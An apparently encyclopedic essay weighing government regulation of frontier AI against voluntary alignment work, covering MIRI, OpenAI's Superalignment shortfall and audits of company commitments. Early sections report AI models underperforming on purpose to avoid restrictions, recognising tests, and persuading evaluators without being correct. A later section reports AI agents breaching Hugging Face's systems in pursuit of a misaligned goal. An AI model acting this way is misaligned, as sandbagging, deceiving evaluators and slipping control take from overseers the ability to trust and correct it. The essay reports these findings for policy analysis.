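# Government regulation of frontier AI as a route to alignment: the arguments for and against

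## What alignment is, and what governments could require

Alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are and nobody is supervising it. The worry that machines might escape human control is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. For most of the field's history, researchers and companies have worked on alignment voluntarily. Some of them now argue that only law can provide the time or enforce the care that alignment needs. Libertarians and others wary of the state reply that government control would also fail, or would do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent.

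The dispute concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those that companies are building to surpass them. These models can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI did one job. Few organisations can afford to make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at the recent rate. Most of the models come from the United States and China. A law on frontier AI would therefore apply to fairly few firms, most of them under the authority of one of those two governments.

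### Why alignment is a technical problem

Engineers train a frontier model rather than writing the rules by which it acts. They feed enormous amounts of data to a large network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output misses its target. The target has to be something a computer can score. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word, which only partly overlaps with its developer's aim of a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

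Misalignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can produce it. One is goal misspecification, where the training target is a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct without becoming more accurate. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which of the two the agent had learned.

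More capable models do not necessarily fix this. A UN scientific panel distinguished two kinds of failure in a September 2026 brief, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A system that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance or by a random slip will usually improve as it becomes more competent. But if a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that its users do not share, better planning can make matters worse, because the system pursues that goal more effectively.

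Testing before release has become a less dependable remedy because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. In some experiments, they scored below their ability when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Training that penalises such behaviour reduces it, but can also yield outputs that monitors fail to catch. Researchers also often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They are working on ways to interpret a network's internal workings and to use some AI systems to oversee others, yet Bengio and colleagues still class alignment as "an open scientific problem". No agreed method exists for showing that a system more capable than its overseers is aligned. The overseers would have to judge work that they cannot fully check, and the experiment on convincing evaluators suggests how their judgement can go wrong.

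Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or making weapons, is a separate problem from misalignment. The criminal law can pursue the people responsible, and developers can train models to refuse certain requests or limit who has access. Misalignment can occur without anyone intending harm. Aligning AI with its users would not solve misuse, because a system that did exactly what its user wanted would also help a user who wanted to commit a crime. The two problems overlap, since a person might instruct a system to escape control, and some rules, such as those on security or testing, affect both. But a law that reduces AI-assisted fraud may do nothing for alignment, and its success would be poor evidence that laws can improve alignment.

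### The legal instruments

A voluntary approach is any effort on alignment that no law requires, such as research, public pledges, company policies, or a pause that a company chooses. The most developed company policies are safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or revised one in 2025. Regulation means rules that a state backs with penalties. The table lists the main instruments from weakest to strongest, with liability at the end because it applies after harm has occurred.

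| Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must publish, or hand to an authority, information about their models, tests and safety plans. |
| Incident reporting | Developers must notify an authority when a system fails, or someone misuses it, in a potentially harmful way. |
| Independent audit | An outside body checks a developer's models and conduct against a standard. |
| Approval before training or release | A developer may not start a training run, or put a model into use, until a regulator agrees. |
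| Halt | The state forbids training beyond a set level, for a fixed period or until some condition holds. |
| Liability | Courts order those responsible for harm to compensate the people they harmed. |

Disclosure and incident reporting leave every decision with the company. They are meant to narrow the gap between what developers and outsiders know. Developers know what data they used, what problems arose in training and how internal tests went, and the leading ones have in-house systems more capable than anything they sell. An audit adds an outsider's judgement, but its effect depends on what happens if the result is bad.

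Approval moves the decision to the state. It is often paired with a safety case, in which the developer sets out its reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a specific use. Aviation and other safety-critical industries use safety cases, which place the burden of proof on the developer. In May 2024, 25 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called for AI safety cases in the journal *Science*. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the group also wanted requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it. They also noted that the US AI Safety Institute, a potential regulator, then had a budget of $10 million a year, compared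 with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

Any rule of this kind must also define which models it covers. Some governments do this by the amount of computation used to train them. That was a reasonable proxy for a model's ability while larger training runs were the main source of improvement, but developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

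Liability already exists under ordinary tort and contract law, and a developer who expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is uncertain whether liability suits general-purpose AI, because victims may struggle to trace an injury to a design choice, and responsibility is spread over the company that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, the business that deployed the product and the person who used it. Damages would also be useless after the worst outcomes that some experts fear.

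### How a rule could bear on alignment

Researchers still have to find a technical method for aligning AI, and no law can supply it. A legislature might help in three ways: by funding the search, by compelling companies to join it, and by holding dangerous systems back in the meantime.

Regulation could give alignment researchers more time before AI systems surpass their overseers, if it slows the growth of capabilities while the research continues. A halt would do this most directly, and an approval process would do it to a lesser extent by adding delays. The gain shrinks if developers in other countries keep going, which is why most proposals for a halt are for an international one. It also shrinks if the research needs the models that the halt forbids.

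A rule could also make developers spend more on safety and produce evidence that their models are safe. According to the same Oxford release, 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. A company that cannot sell a model without a convincing safety case has a commercial reason to fund the research needed to make one. But it may instead spend the money on whatever satisfies the regulator, such as preparing for the required tests. Even many passed evaluations are weak evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

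Finally, governments could prohibit the training or release of unaligned systems. This rule promises the most, but it also depends most heavily on a way to verify alignment, which nobody has. Regulators in mature industries can often hold a product to a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to prove alignment, the rule would ban any system powerful enough to matter, whereas if the regulator had to prove misalignment, approval would be a formality. A workable regime would have to accept lesser evidence, for example that a model lacks the ability to do great damage, or that monitoring would catch it in time. Such evidence is hardest to provide for the powerful systems that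 prompted the rule.

### Libertarianism, and the case on each side

Rights-based libertarians believe that individuals have strong rights over themselves and their property, so a state may use force to stop people from violating those rights but not to make them serve the good of others. Consequence-based libertarians believe that private property and free exchange produce better results than state direction.

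How far evidence can settle the argument depends on the kind of libertarian. On the rights-based view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes it, many economic regulations are unjustified coercion, and showing that one worked would not make it just. A rights-based libertarian would ask whether training a dangerous system already infringes the liberty of the people it endangers. A consequence-based libertarian argues from results, so evidence that a regulation produces better results should, in principle, persuade them.

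Supporters of regulation argue that companies are building systems more capable than people although nobody knows how to align them. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on outsiders (economists call this an externality). Supporters say one company's good intentions cannot change that, and that companies' record on voluntary measures supports their view. They argue that only a state can bind all its domestic competitors at once, and that binding those abroad requires agreements between states. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms, with treaties, institutions and democratic safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

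Opponents doubt that regulation would work as its supporters expect. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can gather and act on the knowledge needed to direct activity well, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. Critics of AI regulation call this the knowledge problem. Opponents also draw on public choice theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* summarises. The theory assumes that politicians seek re-election and that bureaucrats seek larger budgets and more influence. It predicts that wasteful policies will survive when a few people gain a great deal from them and everyone else loses a little. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, is a likely result. On this view, an AI regulator would know less than the companies, protect the largest of them from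 rivals, and be very hard to abolish once it had failed.

Views on regulation do not split neatly between industry and its critics, or between libertarians and everyone else. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of two leading developers, backed international safeguards before the UN Security Council. El Cronista's *UN* reports that President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation in his address to the General Assembly. His objection concerned sovereignty at least as much as liberty.

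### How large the danger is

People who agree on everything above can still disagree about regulation because they expect different things to happen without it. The most serious possibility is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. These experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

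That report covers evidence only from before December 2025, and it concludes that the systems of the day could not cause loss of control in this sense. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together that summer in a real system, not in a laboratory. He adds that this was not the only time misaligned goals had been observed.

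That finding changes the debate, but less than a quick reading suggests. The panel defines loss of control more loosely, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if the situation is reversible. People did stop the agents. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other or of his campaign for controls, although each drew on dozens of other experts.

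Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters of regulation usually stress the risk of waiting, while opponents stress the risk of acting too early. How much weight each risk deserves depends partly on what AI developers do when no law compels them.

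## A decade of voluntary alignment research, and the claim that it failed

The claim that voluntary work on alignment failed comes partly from people who did that work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, gave up on its main technical programme in 2020 and in 2023 began to seek an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Others who shared its fears joined or founded AI companies, hoping to make the technology safe, and some left disappointed. Whether this supports regulation depends on what failed and why.

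### MIRI's research up to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to its January 2024 strategy statement. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built a community of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to human survival. In 2013 it shifted its focus to a research programme called Agent Foundations and to helping the young alignment field outside MIRI get off to a good start.

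Agent Foundations is theoretical work on what it means for something to have goals and act on them. The usual mathematical model separates an agent from its environment, with a fixed channel between them for observations and actions. This model fits real AI systems badly, because they are part of the world they reason about and may have to make a choice while holding predictions about that choice. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes two attempts to do better. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" treat the line between agent and environment as dependent on how one divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" concerns a reasoner whose list of hypotheses about the world may not include the true one. MIRI's researchers valued such frameworks because they thought progress often stalls when people use the wrong concepts.

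In 2017 MIRI added a second line of research that involved much more engineering and became its main effort. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wanted new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a neural network. One reason was that trained networks are hard to interpret, so MIRI looked for parts of cognition that would be understandable by design. It kept most of this work private, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

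By December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory, though he still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and some moved on to other experiments. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, part of it on relocating people during the pandemic.

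Soares stopped largely because he thought the work was going too slowly. In his view, alignment researchers had to succeed before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person in every domain. He saw no use in a project that might succeed in thirty years if AGI might come in ten. He also didn't think others were doing better, since MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from outside MIRI.

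The verdict covers the 2017 programme, not all of MIRI's work. In a later discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" for its time because many of the team's ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The same employee thought a research push involving many people, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

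### The turn to an international halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while continuing some research on a smaller scale and writing down its view of the situation. It had long considered an international agreement to stop AI so difficult that a technical solution was the better hope, despite slow progress. In 2023 it came to consider an international agreement the better hope.

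One cause was a further loss of confidence in the research. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made it more plausible to them that companies could reach dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median respondent expected AGI within nine years.

The other cause was that the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* in March 2023 calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week it was the magazine's most visited page. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer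 opened by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

MIRI therefore set itself three objectives: to win an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain its reasoning to a broad audience, and to continue some research. It expected to prioritise the first two. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. Yudkowsky was still arguing for law in 2026.

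In its statement, MIRI describes policy work as "very unlikely to save us" and adds that every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to succeed. Both options are poor, and a modest change in the estimate for either policy work or the alternatives could reverse the ranking.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a note to the announcement. She agreed that MIRI could help push for effective regulation in the short term, but thought that research was what it did best and should remain a substantial focus. She wanted more of that research to serve regulators directly, for instance by working out which measurements a safety standard could rest on, since a government cannot enforce a standard that nobody knows how to measure. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from hoping for substantial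 regulation in the next one to three years.

### The strategy of working with AI companies

While MIRI worked on theory, others with similar worries joined AI companies. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to this movement, described its thinking in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. The title refers to an imaginary world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners see themselves as one community and go to the same parties. Alexander thought AI companies and AI safety advocates really did relate to each other this way, and he wanted to explain why.

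Safety advocates helped start the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. His co-founder Demis Hassabis talked of pausing development as superintelligence came close, so that the world's best mathematicians could study the systems and perhaps prove things about them. The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's new company for making sure that AI does not destroy the world. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as a still more careful developer.

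The reasoning was that if many developers race to be first, none can take much time for safety, whereas a single careful team with a clear lead could hold back a system until it was confident the system would work. On this view, safety advocates should want the most careful companies to stay in front. A campaign to shame AI developers would do most harm to those capable of feeling shame, which Alexander took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would let firms that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, take the lead. He illustrated the choice with invented dates: superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048.

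Cooperation also brought practical benefits. The companies paid for safety teams, which Alexander considered real and useful, and gave them access to the latest models. Alignment needs people trained in AI, and a movement hostile to the industry might lose them. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results.

Alexander considered regulation that would let only three large companies research AGI, and only slowly. He said that as "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea but would accept it if nothing else would work. He thought China was the biggest obstacle, because American rules would not bind it. When he told policy specialists how hard an agreement with China would be, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. MIRI reached much the same conclusion a year later.

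Some of Alexander's contemporaries were challenging the case against a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* restates his objections to examine whether they justify dismissing the idea. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* also argued for delay. Looking back a year later, its writer thought that people had resisted slowing down for some good reasons and many that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

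The strategy assumed that a careful company would stay careful once it led the field, and would use its lead to work on safety. Alexander was not confident of this. He suspected that OpenAI's creation had started a race with DeepMind, and thought Anthropic too would probably put building dangerous technology first eventually.

### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI soon provided a test of that assumption. In July 2023 it announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that the team was needed because existing techniques rely on people supervising AI, and people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

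The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. To align this researcher, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems' output, and study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods could detect them.

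OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on it in total, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned its members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on having a weaker model control a stronger one, but a source told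 Kahn that the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in *OpenAI #16* from the newsletter thezvi. One researcher said that most of this came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

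Most of these witnesses were anonymous, and some of Kahn's had left the company or feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked him and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models then in development than on theories about later ones.

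The promise was also badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. A share of 1 or 2 per cent in the first year could fit the last reading, but OpenAI closed the team before the later years. In its announcement, OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem, not only to the team, so it could have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so it did not offer him this defence.

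People who say voluntary alignment work failed may mean that alignment remains unsolved, that the companies did not restrain themselves, or that the safety movement sped up the technology it feared. Each claim rests on different evidence and has different implications for regulation.

### Is the unsolved problem a failure of voluntary work?

Bengio and colleagues agree with MIRI that alignment remains unsolved, but this does not show that the research was of the wrong kind. Soares named three possible causes for the failure of his project, and none was the absence of a law. If the theory was flawed, government backing would not have fixed it. MIRI's experience is evidence that alignment is hard. It supports regulation only if the research needs more time than the companies will allow, because a law might then provide that time.

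The sample is also small. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the core problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. A field in that condition can look hopeless shortly before it succeeds, and the commenter worried that a move into policy would leave even fewer people looking for new approaches. But the estimate is one person's impression, and some scientific problems have gone unsolved for centuries despite the work of able people.

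In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a study in which AI systems, working as automated researchers, mitigated ten target failures. OpenAI's 2023 plan centred on an automated alignment researcher, and this result is some evidence that the idea was not fanciful.

MIRI probably wouldn't count it as progress on the real problem. Its 2024 statement describes most of the field's work as "orthogonal to the core difficulties", or as assuming those difficulties away. MIRI is worried about a system smarter than the people checking it. Researchers who can name a failure in advance and tell when it has become less frequent can still check the system. A method that works under those conditions might also work on a system that hides its failures, but success on known failures cannot show that it does.

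Researchers could fully meet MIRI's standard only by testing a method on a system more capable than themselves, which is the experiment MIRI wants to forbid. Almost no result obtained beforehand could therefore persuade MIRI that alignment was on course. Its supporters can reply that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the standard, and that being unable to test a method safely is no reason to think the method is safe. Either way, continued practical successes will reassure people who expect future systems to resemble present ones, but not MIRI.

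The disagreement matters for policy because some advocates say their position depends on alignment being difficult. In the discussion beneath the announcement, one participant worried that apparent progress on alignment, real or not, would cost MIRI its credibility if it had based its message on the problem being hard. A participant defending MIRI's approach replied that the problem was hard, and that if it weren't, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

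### Did the companies restrain themselves?

The Superalignment pledge is good evidence that a company can believe a danger is real, promise substantial resources to address it and then not provide them. OpenAI had said publicly that superintelligence might lead to human extinction. Sutskever, a senior figure at the company, advocated for the work, and OpenAI had named a figure. Kahn's sources thought the team lost its best chance of getting computing power when Sutskever lost his standing in the company, though one of them said the shortages went back to the beginning. A commitment that depends on one executive's influence is fragile, and no outsider could enforce this one.

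OpenAI had stronger internal safeguards than a pledge, and those failed too. A non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had compiled some seventy pages of messages to show that Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. An earlier safeguard was a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company might stop competing with another developer and help it instead. According to the *New Yorker* account that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving this clause his top safety demand during negotiations with Microsoft, and later found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. Altman does not remember the confrontation that Amodei describes.

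Restraint also depends on outsiders learning what companies are doing, and OpenAI had made that harder. It required departing employees to sign agreements that could take away shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. After journalists exposed the terms, Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Fortune (2024) reported that more safety staff left over the summer of 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman.

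All of this evidence concerns OpenAI, and some of the testimony comes from people who fell out with its management or, in Amodei's case, now run a competitor. Other developers' records and later promises have to be assessed separately. It is also unclear how OpenAI would have behaved without any safety advocates. It might have been more reckless, and Alexander thought in 2022 that the companies' safety teams did good work. The evidence shows that voluntary measures did not bind OpenAI when they became burdensome, but it cannot show that they made no difference.

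This failure supports regulation more directly than the technical one does, because a state can penalise a company for breaking a commitment. Yet a law would have faced the same problem of definition. "Twenty per cent of computing power for alignment" cannot be enforced until somebody defines what counts as alignment work, what period the commitment covers, and what total the percentage is taken from. A company could satisfy a loose definition by relabelling ordinary product testing as alignment work.

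### Did the safety movement speed AI up?

Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst of industry, makes the harshest charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He argues that people who warned of superintelligence mainly succeeded in convincing entrepreneurs that it was achievable and immensely powerful, and so inspired the companies they now want to stop. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made a similar accusation some months earlier.

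Landau-Taylor's evidence is a series of financial and personal ties between the movement and AI companies. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to MIRI's predecessor and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the same risks, and co-founded OpenAI within months. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Anthropic took $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then another major donor to the movement. From 2015, the movement's leaders invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences. Landau-Taylor adds that in 2013 he asked two prominent figures, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might start an arms race, and both found it entirely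 plausible.

The links are hard to dismiss, and advocates of the cooperative strategy concede many of them. Alexander, for example, writes that safety advocates founded the best AI companies and led investment in them. The companies also used their concern for safety to attract staff. *The New Yorker* reported that early recruits took large pay cuts to join OpenAI when it was a non-profit, and Leike told the magazine that the Superalignment team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

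Landau-Taylor's claim that the movement accelerated AI, however, depends on what would have happened without it, and he gives no estimate of that. Large technology firms had their own reasons to pursue AI, and someone else might have built similar systems one year later or ten years later. If the difference was only a year, the movement had little effect on the pace of AI. The movement plausibly did accelerate AI, but by an unknown amount.

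His argument about regulation is separate. He expects that if campaigners persuade the US government that AI is decisive for humanity's future, the government will develop it for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful technology for a hundred years. The same researchers would then do the same work in government laboratories. He also doubts that delay helps, because he thinks American institutions are becoming less competent and would be less able to handle a later crisis.

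In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of his essay, *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one partly sympathetic contributor argued that AI, if truly dangerous, will probably do serious damage well before it threatens everyone, and that slower development leaves more time to notice, respond and correct mistakes. Delay could then help even if governments themselves do not improve, because they would have better information. The argument fails if humanity cannot recover from the first serious failure.

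Both sides can use the acceleration charge. Supporters of regulation can take it as proof that working with the companies was a mistake and that compulsion is the only option left. Opponents can argue that people who misjudged how their advocacy would affect entrepreneurs may also misjudge how it will affect governments.

### Would regulation do better?

The argument that governments should regulate because voluntary work failed is incomplete. It also needs the premise that regulation would do better, which the record of voluntary research cannot establish. If one drug has not helped a patient, there may be good reason to try another, but the first drug's failure is not evidence that the second works.

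MIRI accepts the need for the premise, since it presents its choice as a comparison. But the evidence it gave in January 2024 for placing more hope in governments was nearly all about attention: a widely read article, statements by eminent scientists, and a serious conversation in the Senate. This evidence gives reason to think that politicians would listen, but not that states would agree on a halt, that the agreement would hold, or that researchers would use the time well. Thiergart's dissent and Landau-Taylor's attack both concern this gap, though Thiergart doubted only that substantial regulation would come soon, while Landau-Taylor expects government involvement to make matters worse.

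The premise also varies with the rule. A requirement to report how much computing power goes to safety would have exposed the Superalignment shortfall, if the law defined the terms, and it could succeed without solving alignment. An international halt would have to achieve far more. MIRI wants it to last until humanity's understanding has drastically changed, and concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to go on. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather not leave that judgement to people as they are now. They want humanity to enhance its own intelligence first, so that smarter people can work on alignment. Landau-Taylor calculates that even on wildly optimistic assumptions this would mean a fifty-year ban, with twenty-five years to develop the technology and twenty-five for the enhanced children to grow up and start work.

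## Audits of what AI companies promised

The shortfall in OpenAI's Superalignment pledge became public because people who knew the team talked to journalists. Researchers without such sources can still audit a promise from public documents. They turn its wording into a list of questions, look for the answers in what the company has published, and add up a score. This lets them compare many companies on the same terms. But the score measures what a company has disclosed, and a company may do more or less than it discloses.

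### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

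*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The commitments included no test of whether a company had done enough, so the researchers used the original wording to break the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and work "to proactively manage the risks of AI". Wang and colleagues wrote one indicator for each of the first four promises. For each company, they gathered blog posts, technical papers, product policies and similar documents, and used an AI search tool to look for more. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described,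 and zero otherwise. Three points out of four would give a company 75 per cent for this commitment.

The promise to manage risks proactively, arguably the most important of the five, has no indicator. Because the scoring is yes-or-no, a company that had published a few safety papers could earn the same point for advancing safety research as one that had spent a fifth of its computing power on it. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so what Kahn's sources said about the Superalignment team could not count against OpenAI.

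OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, the equivalent of 25 of the 30 points. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six had signed in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues report that earlier signatories tended to score higher. This does not show that signing early made companies more careful, because the same six made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and had more reason than most to document their work on frontier models. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off.

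The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points.

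That result is alarming if it means companies leave their models open to theft, but they may only be keeping their security arrangements secret. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think companies could disclose more without endangering security. They also say some commitments did not suit every signatory, since a firm that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights to protect.

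A high score also doesn't show that a pledge changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same things without it. The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, and the administration that received them has left office. After Donald Trump's election in November 2024, a reporter asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some explicitly said that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't mean that a company abandoned its promises, but nobody could require an answer.

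Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, apply only to companies they suit, and require those companies to report, for example after six months. These changes are possible without legislation.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework should be easier to audit, because the company writes it about its own work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul. It examined only what the documents committed each company to do, not whether the company had done it.

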